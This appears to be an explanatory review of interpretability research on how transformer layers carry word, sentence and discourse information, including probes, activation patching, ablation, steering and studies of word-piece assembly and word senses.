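# How meaning and discourse-level information are distributed across transformer layers

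## Layers, hidden states and the methods used to study them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It does this through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, starting with little more than the identity of each word and ending with the information it needs to continue the text sensibly. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how such networks compute what they do. Researchers in this field study which layers carry the meaning of single words, which carry the meaning of a sentence or the link between two sentences, and whether any layer carries a plan for text that the model has not yet written. This also matters in practice because engineers can change a model's output by altering the numbers at one layer, and they have to choose which layer to alter.

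### One sentence on its way through a model

*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025), a study of how models handle links between clauses, uses the example "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed". Before a model processes this sentence, a program splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies are large (Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models have 151,643 ordinary tokens), but rare words are still split into several tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). For simplicity, this section assumes that each word in the sentence about Bob is one token and that the comma is another, for a total of nine.

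The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Older models add a second vector that marks the token's position. Most recent models introduce position later, in the attention step, so the two occurrences of "is" enter their first layer as identical vectors. Any later difference between them has to come from the other tokens.

Attention is the step that brings it. In each layer a set of attention heads, working in parallel, moves information from one position to another. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $w_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and then adds up the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, after multiplying them by a learned matrix $W$:

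$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, h_j W$$

The weights sum to one, and the head recomputes them for each text. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets the vector at "but" take in information from "hungry" and not from "canteen", which comes later. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that a head has two separable parts, one that determines which positions to draw on and one that determines what to copy from them.

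The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, follows attention and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (the block's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. If attention has just brought information about "canteen" to the second "is", the feed-forward block can combine it with the information already there.

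Neither step overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{feedforward}_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $h_i^{0}$ is the embedding. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block, which is a common simplification. The sequence of hidden states at one position, from the embedding to the top layer, is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced this view of transformers, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. This makes it hard to say where in the stack a piece of information is, because a researcher who finds it at layer 20 may be looking at something that layer 3 added.

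At the top, one more matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p = \text{softmax}(h_i^{L} W_U)$$

The model makes this prediction at every position, including after "Bob". To generate text, the program uses only the prediction after the last token. If that token is "closed", a full stop might be the most likely next token. The program picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again.

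### Relative depth

Models vary widely in their number of layers. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 for the model with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its matrices) and 80 for the one with 72 billion. Layer 20 is therefore 71% of the way up the smaller model but only 25% of the way up the larger one, so readers need to know which model a paper studied to interpret an effect reported "at layer 20". Parameter count doesn't reliably indicate the number of layers, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 36, more than the 7-billion-parameter model.

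To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers use relative depth, a layer's position as a share of the total number of layers. Conventions for calculating it vary slightly. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that take in images as well as text, numbers the layers from 0 and divides by $L-1$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The first layer is then at 0 and the last at 1, and the layer numbered 20 in a 28-layer model is at 74%. Hugging Face's widely used library also returns the embeddings as an extra entry before the layers, as its *Model outputs* page documents, so a 28-layer model has 29 sets of hidden states. A difference of one layer between papers may therefore be a difference in counting. Relative depth matches layers only by position. As the chart-reading study cautions about its own formula, layers at the same relative depth in two models need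 not compute the same thing.

### Encoders and decoders

The model described so far is a decoder, the type behind GPT, Llama, Qwen and nearly all current chat systems. Much of the older research on layers used BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. An encoder has no causal mask. BERT was trained to restore randomly hidden words from the text on both sides and to tell whether one sentence follows another, as Hugging Face's *BERT* page explains. The hidden state at "but" can therefore draw on "closed" in BERT but not in a decoder, where only the last position has access to the whole sentence. This is why studies of decoders often represent a sentence by the hidden state of its final token or an average over all tokens. The difference is also a reason to be careful when applying results about depth from one type of model to the other.

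### Word, sentence, relation, plan

Even a short sentence contains several kinds of information, so a claim about "meaning" in a layer could refer to any of them.

Word meaning is the smallest level. "Canteen" can mean a place to eat or a soldier's water flask, and "closed" applies differently to a business and to a door. Each word's embedding is the same whichever sense is meant, so the sense has to be determined from the surrounding words. Syntax is the grammatical arrangement of the words. Here, "canteen" is the subject of the second "is", and "but" joins two independent clauses. "Bob is tall, but the library is green" has the same syntax.

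Sentence meaning is what the whole sentence asserts, and it depends on both the words and their arrangement. "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed" and "The canteen is hungry, but Bob is closed" have the same words and the same kind of structure, but the second would mean something quite different. Linguists call it composition when a larger meaning is built from smaller ones and the way they combine.

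A discourse relation holds between clauses or sentences. Miao and Kan follow the Penn Discourse Treebank annotation scheme and describe it in four parts: a first argument ("Bob is hungry"), a connective ("but"), a second argument ("the canteen is closed") and the relation itself. Here "but" signals a Comparison relation, because we expect Bob to eat when he is hungry, and the closed canteen goes against that expectation. In "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen", the relation is Contingency, roughly cause and result. The contrast in the first example depends on both clauses together, which makes it discourse-level information. Such information also includes consistency across a text and the structure of a story.

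Finally, a model that has just processed "closed" might already represent something about the next sentence, for example that Bob will eat an apple instead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count this as planning only if it meets two conditions. The internal representation of "apple" must cause the model to write "apple" later, and it must also cause the model to write preceding words that fit "apple", such as "an" rather than "a". A model that merely drifts towards "apple" one token at a time fails the second condition.

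### Reading hidden states

The oldest of the common tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. To look for discourse relations, one would run a few thousand two-clause texts through the model, save the hidden state $h$ of each text's last token at some layer, label each text Comparison or Contingency, and fit a matrix $W_P$ so that

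$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(h W_P)$$

gives the right label as often as possible. The accuracy on texts kept out of the training set then measures how readable the relation is at that layer, and a separate probe for each layer yields a curve over depth. High accuracy does not establish that the model makes any use of the property.

The logit lens, a second way of reading hidden states, needs no training. It applies the model's own output map, $\text{softmax}(h_i^{l} W_U)$, at a layer $l$ below the top to show which tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers did not exist. After "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is", one could list the top-ranked tokens layer by layer and see where "closed" first appears. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never surface as a top-ranked token.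 The method also assumes that middle layers encode information in the same directions as the last layer. Where that assumption fails, researchers can train a small correction for each layer, as in the "tuned lens" that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

Sparse features address a different difficulty. The individual numbers in a hidden state do not come with labels, and on the usual account a concept corresponds to a direction that runs across many of them, with more concepts in the model than there are numbers in the vector. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of features, typically 16 to 128 times as long according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*:

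$$z = \sigma(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training pushes $\hat{h}$ to match $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at or near zero. Researchers hope that each active entry stands for one recognisable thing. To find out what an entry stands for, they collect the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens that it makes more probable. A feature that is active on "canteen", "cafeteria" and "mess hall" would get a label such as "places to eat".

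A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes this as a move from representations to computation, because a transcoder gives a readable version of a computational step rather than of a vector. Hanna and Ameisen replace all of a model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders and trace how a feature in one layer raises or lowers features in later layers. They can also set a single feature to zero and see how the output changes. Autoencoders and transcoders only approximate the original model, so explanations based on them omit whatever they fail to reconstruct.

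### Changing hidden states

To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose that a model continues "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is" with "closed", and "Bob is hungry, and the canteen is" with "open". The researcher runs the "and" prompt and saves its hidden states, runs the "but" prompt for comparison, and then runs the "but" prompt once more, this time overwriting the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one, $\tilde{h}_i^{l}$. With $F$ as the logit of "open" minus the logit of "closed", the effect of the patch is

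$$\Delta = F(\text{but-prompt},\ h_i^{l} \leftarrow \tilde{h}_i^{l}) - F(\text{but-prompt})$$

The experiment then repeats the patch at every layer and position. The results at the extremes are known in advance, because overwriting the embedding of "but" amounts to changing the word, and overwriting the last token's top-layer state copies the answer. The layers in between are more informative. At some depth a patch at "but" stops having an effect, because later positions already contain the relevant information from it, and at some depth a patch at the final "is" begins to have one.

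Such an experiment traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English and concern Bob, so it will not detect the parts of the model that deal with English or with Bob. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) add in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect.

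Ablation removes part of the model's computation instead of exchanging it. The researcher sets the output of an attention head or a feed-forward block to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures what the model loses. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for these numbers. The researcher can also skip an entire layer, or delete a single direction $u$ (of length one) from the hidden state $h$ by computing $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$. Ablation is less selective than patching. If a head carries both the contrast in "but" and the fact that the text is English, ablating it removes both, and the model may end up in a state that no real text would produce.

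A steering vector is a direction $v$ that an engineer adds to the hidden states at a chosen layer while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Commonly, $v$ is the difference between the average hidden state over texts that have some quality, such as cheerfulness, and the average over texts that have the opposite quality. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. This strength should be judged by the length of $\alpha v$ relative to that of $h$, because adding a vector of length 10 is a large change to a hidden state of length 20 but a negligible one to a hidden state of length 1,000. Researchers use patching and ablation mostly for diagnosis and steering usually to change the model's text, though steering also gives evidence about what later layers do with a direction that has been added.

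## What it means to say that information is at a layer

Probes, patches and ablations all give curves over depth, and papers tend to describe all of these curves by saying that a layer "encodes" some information or that the information is "at" layer 12. This can mean three things. The information may be readable at the layer, so that a simple probe can recover it from the hidden states there. The model may use the information from that layer, so that changing it there changes the model's output. Or the layer may compute the information, meaning that it was not readable anywhere in the layer's input and the layer's own attention or feed-forward block makes it readable.

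All of this assumes a limit on how powerful the probe is. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of them. A good parser could work out a sentence's grammar from its words, so the embeddings already determine it. This is one reason many researchers use only linear probes. It also means that computing something, in this context, is putting it into a simple form.

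### A signal that later layers copy

In an imaginary 28-layer model processing the sentence about Bob, the feed-forward block of layer 3 might resolve "canteen" to mean a place to eat and not a flask, by adding a direction for that sense to the hidden state at "canteen". No later layer removes this direction. At layer 10, an attention head copies it to the second "is", the position from which the model predicts the next word. At layer 18, the feed-forward block responds to the direction at that position by raising the logit of "closed".

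A probe at "canteen" does about equally well at every layer from 3 to 28, although only layer 3 worked out the word's sense. A probe at "is" stays at chance through layer 9 and succeeds from layer 10, so a researcher who probed only that position would place the sense seven layers too high. Patching the hidden state at "canteen" changes the prediction from layer 3 to layer 9 but not afterward, because the head at layer 10 has already copied the sense to "is". Patching at "is" works from layer 10 onward. Ablation can also mislead, because removing the head at layer 10 breaks the prediction even though that head only copied the sense from "canteen".

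Real experiments find this kind of cut-off. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* patches selected hidden states between minimally different prompts and measures how often the model's answer flips at each layer. In Llama-family models, patches flip the answer up to a certain layer and then largely stop doing so. The paper calls this layer the onset and interprets it as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. That may be right, but the imaginary model would also show a cut-off at "canteen", even though only copying happens there at layer 10.

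### The BERT pipeline argument of 2019

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next parsed the grammar, and others identified names, who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Two 2019 papers popularised the idea that BERT's layers repeat this sequence.

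Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight such tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT, with its weights fixed. They measured depth in two ways. First, they gave a probe a weighted mix of all layers and let it learn the mixing weights, so that a high weight marked a layer that helped the probe. Second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. Both measures gave the same broad order: parts of speech, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

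Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed each layer of the 12-layer version of BERT, mostly using the hidden state of the special token that opens every input. They grouped ten properties of sentences into surface, syntactic and semantic ones, and concluded that BERT captures surface properties in its bottom layers, syntactic properties in the middle layers and semantic properties in the top layers.

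| Property | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
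| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Written out, the argument that readers took from these papers has four premises:

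1. If a probe can predict a property from a layer's hidden states, the layer represents that property.
2. Probes do best on surface properties in the low layers, on syntax in the middle and on semantics higher up.
3. The layer where a property is most readable is the layer where the model works it out, for later layers to build on.
4. The resulting order is that of the classical pipeline.

Tenney and colleagues warned that we can't learn how a model uses a pattern just by observing it with a probe. But in their abstract they also wrote of "regions responsible for each step", which is a claim about computation. Their result became famous in that form, as the claim that BERT carries out the pipeline's steps from bottom to top.

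### How firm the order is

The table shows a looser ordering than the summary does. Accuracy peaks in the low layers for sentence length and in the top layers for random replacement. But accuracy on the "semantic" question of whether the subject is singular peaks at layer 6, three layers below the peak for the "syntactic" question of disturbed word order. Accuracy for tense varies by only half a point between layers 5 and 12, so its peak at layer 9 means very little.

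Tenney and colleagues found that adding layers improved the scores most in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Syntax was fairly easy to localise, but for some semantic tasks the weights were close to uniform over the whole network. Some individual sentences also departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", their probes first classed Toronto as a place. They changed this to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic role had become clear, whereas a strict pipeline would have classified names before roles.

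Later work on BERT supports a weaker version of the order, in which smaller units tend to become readable at earlier layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) finds a similar sequence in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but the weights rise and fall across the layers, and the paper advises against relying on a single best layer. *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports that, within syntax, small units such as subject phrases emerge lower in BERT than the structure that connects the whole clause to its main verb.

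Some of the apparent order may not come from linguistic processing. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, cite Niu and colleagues (2022) for the finding that earlier layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. Their own experiment shows how position can produce such an effect. They probed Llama 3 models for rhetorical parallels, passages in Augustine's sermons that repeat a pattern. A baseline that had only the distance between the passages scored 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The probes scored about 0.73 in early layers and about 0.93 in layers 8 and 9, so this rise could reflect position even though it looks like an abstract property emerging with depth.

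### Probes that memorise

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. "Canteen" is always a noun, so a probe that can identify the word can look up its part of speech without any help from the model's grammar. Hewitt and Liang measure this with control tasks. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in a standard part-of-speech scheme, keep it the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising. Its selectivity is then

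$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tried this on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and is not a transformer. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the first. This matters for the bottom of the BERT pipeline because, in one of the datasets that Tenney and colleagues used, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before the model uses any context.

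*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give a word the same label in every sentence, so "love" can never be a noun in one and a verb in another. It argues that such a task looks nothing like natural language and that a pure memoriser is the best model for it. The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a baseline for probe results. Researchers also adapt the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control,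 so they must have picked up more than position.

### Information that the model does not need

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from the encoders with 78–83% accuracy, about as well as from encoders trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a separate comparison, starting from random embeddings cut the probe's accuracy from 75–84% to 60–63%, where guessing gives 50%.

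Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Amnesic Probing* about BERT, which, unlike these encoders, is a transformer. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states and measured the effect on BERT's word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed the predictions. The third premise of the pipeline argument depends on such a correlation. Rhyme words are a later example, since some can be read in advance without driving what the model writes.

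Comparing probes with a model's answers is a weaker test. When McGovern and colleagues asked the Llama models to rank the rhetorical parallels, the score fell from 0.93 to between 0.17 and 0.18. But the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove spatial cues, and distance was the cue that best predicted the answer. The drop therefore does not establish that the models have the information and fail to use it.

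### Peak depth and centre of mass

Papers usually reduce a probe's curve to one or two numbers. Peak depth is the layer with the highest accuracy. The centre of mass is the average layer index, weighted by accuracy. With $a_l$ as the accuracy at layer $l$, Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, define it as

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{0 \cdot a_0 + 1 \cdot a_1 + 2 \cdot a_2 + \dots + (L-1) \cdot a_{L-1}}{a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{L-1}}$$

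Suppose a probe scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 at layers 0 to 4. The peak is at layer 0, but the centre of mass is $(0 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0)/3.0 = 1.7$, close to the 2.0 that a flat curve would give. If the probe chooses between two equally common labels, it does no better than guessing at layers 2 to 4, yet those layers still raise the centre of mass. Subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a centre of mass of 0.2.

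If a probing curve is flat across layers, its centre of mass falls in the middle of the stack, regardless of which layers do the relevant computation. Diera and Scherp's own results illustrate this difficulty. They probed three decoders for relations between words, such as synonyms and antonyms, and concluded that most of the signal sits in the middle layers. The centres of mass were all near the middle, but the curves were fairly flat, and the peaks shifted from model to model in no consistent order.

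Subtracting a floor creates the opposite problem. With a floor of 0.80, scores of 0.80 at four layers and 0.81 at the top layer become 0 and 0.01, so a difference of 0.01 puts the centre of mass at the top layer. Neither version detects copying. In the imaginary 28-layer model, the sense of "canteen" is equally readable from layer 3 to layer 28, so its centre of mass above chance is layer 15.5 and the location of its peak depends on noise.

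The "expected layer" of Tenney and colleagues copes better with this, because it credits a layer only with what it adds to all the layers below:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,(S_l - S_{l-1})}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} (S_l - S_{l-1})}$$

Here $S_l$ is the score of a probe with access to layers 0 to $l$. If the scores for layers 0 to 4 are 0.60, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90, the gains are 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 and 0, and the expected layer is 1.4. A later copy of the same information at the same position adds no gain, but a copy that arrives from another position does. The measure is therefore closer to the layer where information first becomes readable than to the layer where the model computes it.

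### Fifty-eight features in ten models

How researchers obtain the vectors matters as much as how they summarise the curve. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed five encoders and five decoders for 58 properties of English words, mostly from human ratings and reaction times. These included a word's frequency, concreteness and pleasantness, and how strongly people associate it with touch or smell. They took hidden states for each word alone, for the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 natural sentences containing the word. They subtracted the result for shuffled ratings from each score, and measured the centre of mass above the least selective layer.

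Context made all 58 properties easier to decode and changed the layers where they seemed to be. Decoding curves for words in isolation were sharper and peaked at later layers, while those for words in context were flat, staying at 80 to 90% of their maximum through large parts of the network. The differences between extraction methods were about as large as those between models, so two papers could place meaning at different layers just because they used different extraction methods.

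The last layer was never the best for any property in any model. In the decoders, the top fifth of the stack contained less than 1% of the best layers. In the encoders, it contained 7% with the shuffled baseline subtracted from the score and 30% without the subtraction. Tikhomirova and Wulff stress that when a linear probe reads a property poorly near the top, the information may still be there in a form the probe misses.

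The properties still followed a rough order, with frequency and similar properties centred in lower layers than emotional and sensory ones. When the vectors came from natural sentences, this order correlated positively between every pair of models (above 0.3 throughout, and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type). This is better evidence for a shared order than the BERT papers had, but it covers only single words and only information that can be read from the vectors.

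### Readable early, used late

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) separates reading information from using it within one experiment. It studies how expert the model's dialogue partner is, a property that no single word states. The dialogues are synthetic research-planning conversations between personas at four levels of expertise, all played by models. Probes for the partner's expertise were most accurate in the early layers and fell to near chance before the midpoint of the network.

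The researchers then patched in the difference between levels of expertise at different layers and measured the effect on a fixed readout in a late layer. At the layer where probes performed best, the patch barely changed the readout. Past the midpoint, almost all of the same difference reached the readout, an effect more than ten times as large. The transition appeared at the same layer with a random control matched for content and in a test without probes.

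Probe accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a layer for intervention. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) likewise finds middle layers where probes do well but steering is weak. Still, the partner study covers one model, and its readout is an internal measurement rather than the text the model writes. A late patch also passes through fewer layers before a late readout. Since probes find almost nothing about expertise past the midpoint, the result is better evidence of what a change there would do than of what the model normally holds there.

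### The evidence each claim needs

To show that information is readable at a layer, a researcher needs a simple probe that does well on new texts and clearly better than it does on a control task. It should also beat a probe given only the embeddings or the token's position. The result holds for a particular way of extracting the vectors, so a claim about depth is safer if it also holds for other extraction methods.

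To show that a model uses information at a layer, researchers must intervene at that layer, measure the effect on the model's own output, and compare it with the effect of a control change of similar size. Diera and Scherp patch features, but they measure the effect on their probe's decision and explicitly make no claim about the model's predictions. An intervention that has no effect does not prove the information is unused, since the model may hold a second copy of it.

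Showing that a layer computes something takes the most work. The researcher has to establish that the information is readable in the layer's output but not readable in its input at any position its attention heads can draw on. Any patching or ablation has to target what the layer's own attention or feed-forward block added, because the whole hidden state also includes everything from the layers below. Often there may be no single layer that computes the information. For some of the semantic tasks in BERT, Tenney and colleagues saw scores improve gradually across nearly the whole stack.

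## From word pieces to word meaning to combined meaning

Language models assemble words from their pieces, and this is one of the computations that researchers have traced most closely to particular layers. Tokenizers split words according to how often character sequences occur, so many pieces mean nothing on their own. Some hidden state has to represent the whole word before later layers can work with it.

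### How a model reassembles a split word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Llama 2 7B, a decoder with 32 layers. They collected 8,933 English words that the model's vocabulary contains as single tokens and split them artificially, for example "table" into "ta" and "ble". For every word, they could then compare the split version with the hidden state that the model produces for the intact word. Their recovery score, which they call canonicity, is

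$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{30}_{\text{last piece}},\ h^{30}_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score measures how closely the state at the last piece resembles the state for the intact word, near the top of the stack. Among the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts words such as "technology", but after "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word.

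To find where the model combines word pieces, Busigin and Pinter patched between successful and failed splits. "Po" plus "or" gives a good representation of "poor" (0.91), but "err" plus "or" gives a bad one of "error" (0.48). Both words end in the same piece, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece through attention. Patches before layer 1 (the second layer, since the paper counts from zero) had no effect. Copying layer 1's attention output from the successful run into the failed one moved the final state 53% of the way to the successful run's word. The same patch had about an eighth of the effect in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect is larger than the information that usually passes between neighbouring words would explain.

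Attention adds a small signal tied to the first piece. Three heads account for most of this signal, and the vectors they write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. The feed-forward block then assembles the word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" (0.94) and "fo" plus "od" (0.51), attention writes nearly the same vector in both runs. Patching that vector closes 1% of the gap, while patching the output of layer 1's feed-forward block closes 53%.

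Setting that block's output at the second piece to zero lowers the recovery score from 0.95 to 0.78. This is still well above the scores of the failed splits, so layer 1 can't be solely responsible for the recovery. Ablating the feed-forward block of layer 0 lowers the score by a similar amount, although no information from the first piece has reached the second position by then, so the ablation would not have singled out layer 1 without the patching results. Scaling the layer 1 block's output up from zero to its normal size raised the score smoothly, with no threshold. Busigin and Pinter take this as evidence against the view that the block recognises the pieces and looks up a stored word.

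Longer words take a few more layers. A patch at the last piece closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The pieces in between relay information from the first. Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested. Assembly took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in older models that add a learned vector for each position. They suggest that direct access to distance makes it easier for attention to find the preceding piece, but they haven't tested this.

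All of these words have a single-token form, which the method needs for comparison. "Colosseum" has no single-token form in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so we can't tell from this experiment whether names and technical terms like it go through the same two steps.

Some evidence suggests that model families differ. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran two pieces of a word through a model separately, added the resulting vectors, and fitted one rotation for all words that best aligned these sums with the vectors of the intact words. They then tested on new words whether each rotated sum was closest to the vector of the right word. This worked well in most layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and until the late layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1 it worked moderately well for the embeddings but failed almost immediately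 after them. When the Llama models received both pieces together, however, the sums matched well in the middle layers. That fits the two-step account, in which attention has to connect the pieces. The Gemma result doesn't contradict this account, because two separately computed vectors can add up to something close to the whole word's vector even if the model never adds them.

### Word senses and relations between words

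A vector for the whole word still doesn't specify which sense the word has in the text. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "current", which can refer to electricity, a bank account or the sea.

Marques and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who tested Llama 2, a decoder, on whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Word meaning was most readable around layers 6 to 8 of 32, or 19–25% of the way up, whereas in encoders later layers usually do better. Two differences probably contribute. A decoder must turn the state at each word into a prediction of the next one, while an encoder like BERT is trained to restore words at their own positions. A decoder also can't use later words, so its state at "current" in "current account" can't draw on "account", and the clue to the sense may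 never reach the position that the researcher probes.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Marques and colleagues report that the vectors for the two senses are most distinct in the middle layers and grow similar again by the top, even while the predictions continue to diverge. Swapping hidden states between the two senses had little effect in early layers but almost completely determined the output in late ones.

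A late swap almost inevitably affects the prediction, because a state near the top practically contains the prediction already. An early swap may fail because later layers can recover the original sense from the surrounding words. The more useful finding is that two late vectors can be similar and still lead to different words, so similarity is a poor test of whether a model distinguishes two senses.

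*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) also finds that uses of a word are similar in early layers, least similar in the middle and partly similar again at the end. This U shape appears in all of the paper's comparison conditions, so the late rise in similarity probably reflects a general shift of hidden states towards the output vocabulary and has little to do with word senses. The paper also shows that GPT-2 uses sense-specific neurons. For "bank", it tracks the probabilities of words that indicate the sense, such as "loan" and "river". Across ten ambiguous words, ablating neurons selected for one sense was 5 to 72 times more targeted than ablating neurons chosen without regard to sense.

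Relations between words are harder to place, because Diera and Scherp found that probe accuracy barely changed with depth and depended much more on the relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged over layers was 91% for antonyms, 80% for more specific terms (dog to beagle), 72% for synonyms and 66% for more general terms (dog to animal). Diera and Scherp used different words in the training and test pairs, so the probes could not simply memorise words. Spelling may still have helped with antonyms, since many pairs, such as "happy" and "unhappy", differ only by a prefix.

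### Items, pairs and analogies in one model

These depths are difficult to compare because the studies use different models and methods. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) avoids part of this problem by testing three sizes of meaning with similar probes in the same model, Llama-3.2-3B.

For single items, Bogdan ran short texts such as "An apple" through the model and trained a classifier at each layer to predict whether the object has some property, such as being edible. The data covered 300 objects and 20 properties that people had listed for them. Accuracy rose from the embeddings to a peak in layers 2 to 7, then fell, and rose again slightly at the end. Bogdan suggests that the initial rise may occur because the model first has to unify words split into several tokens.

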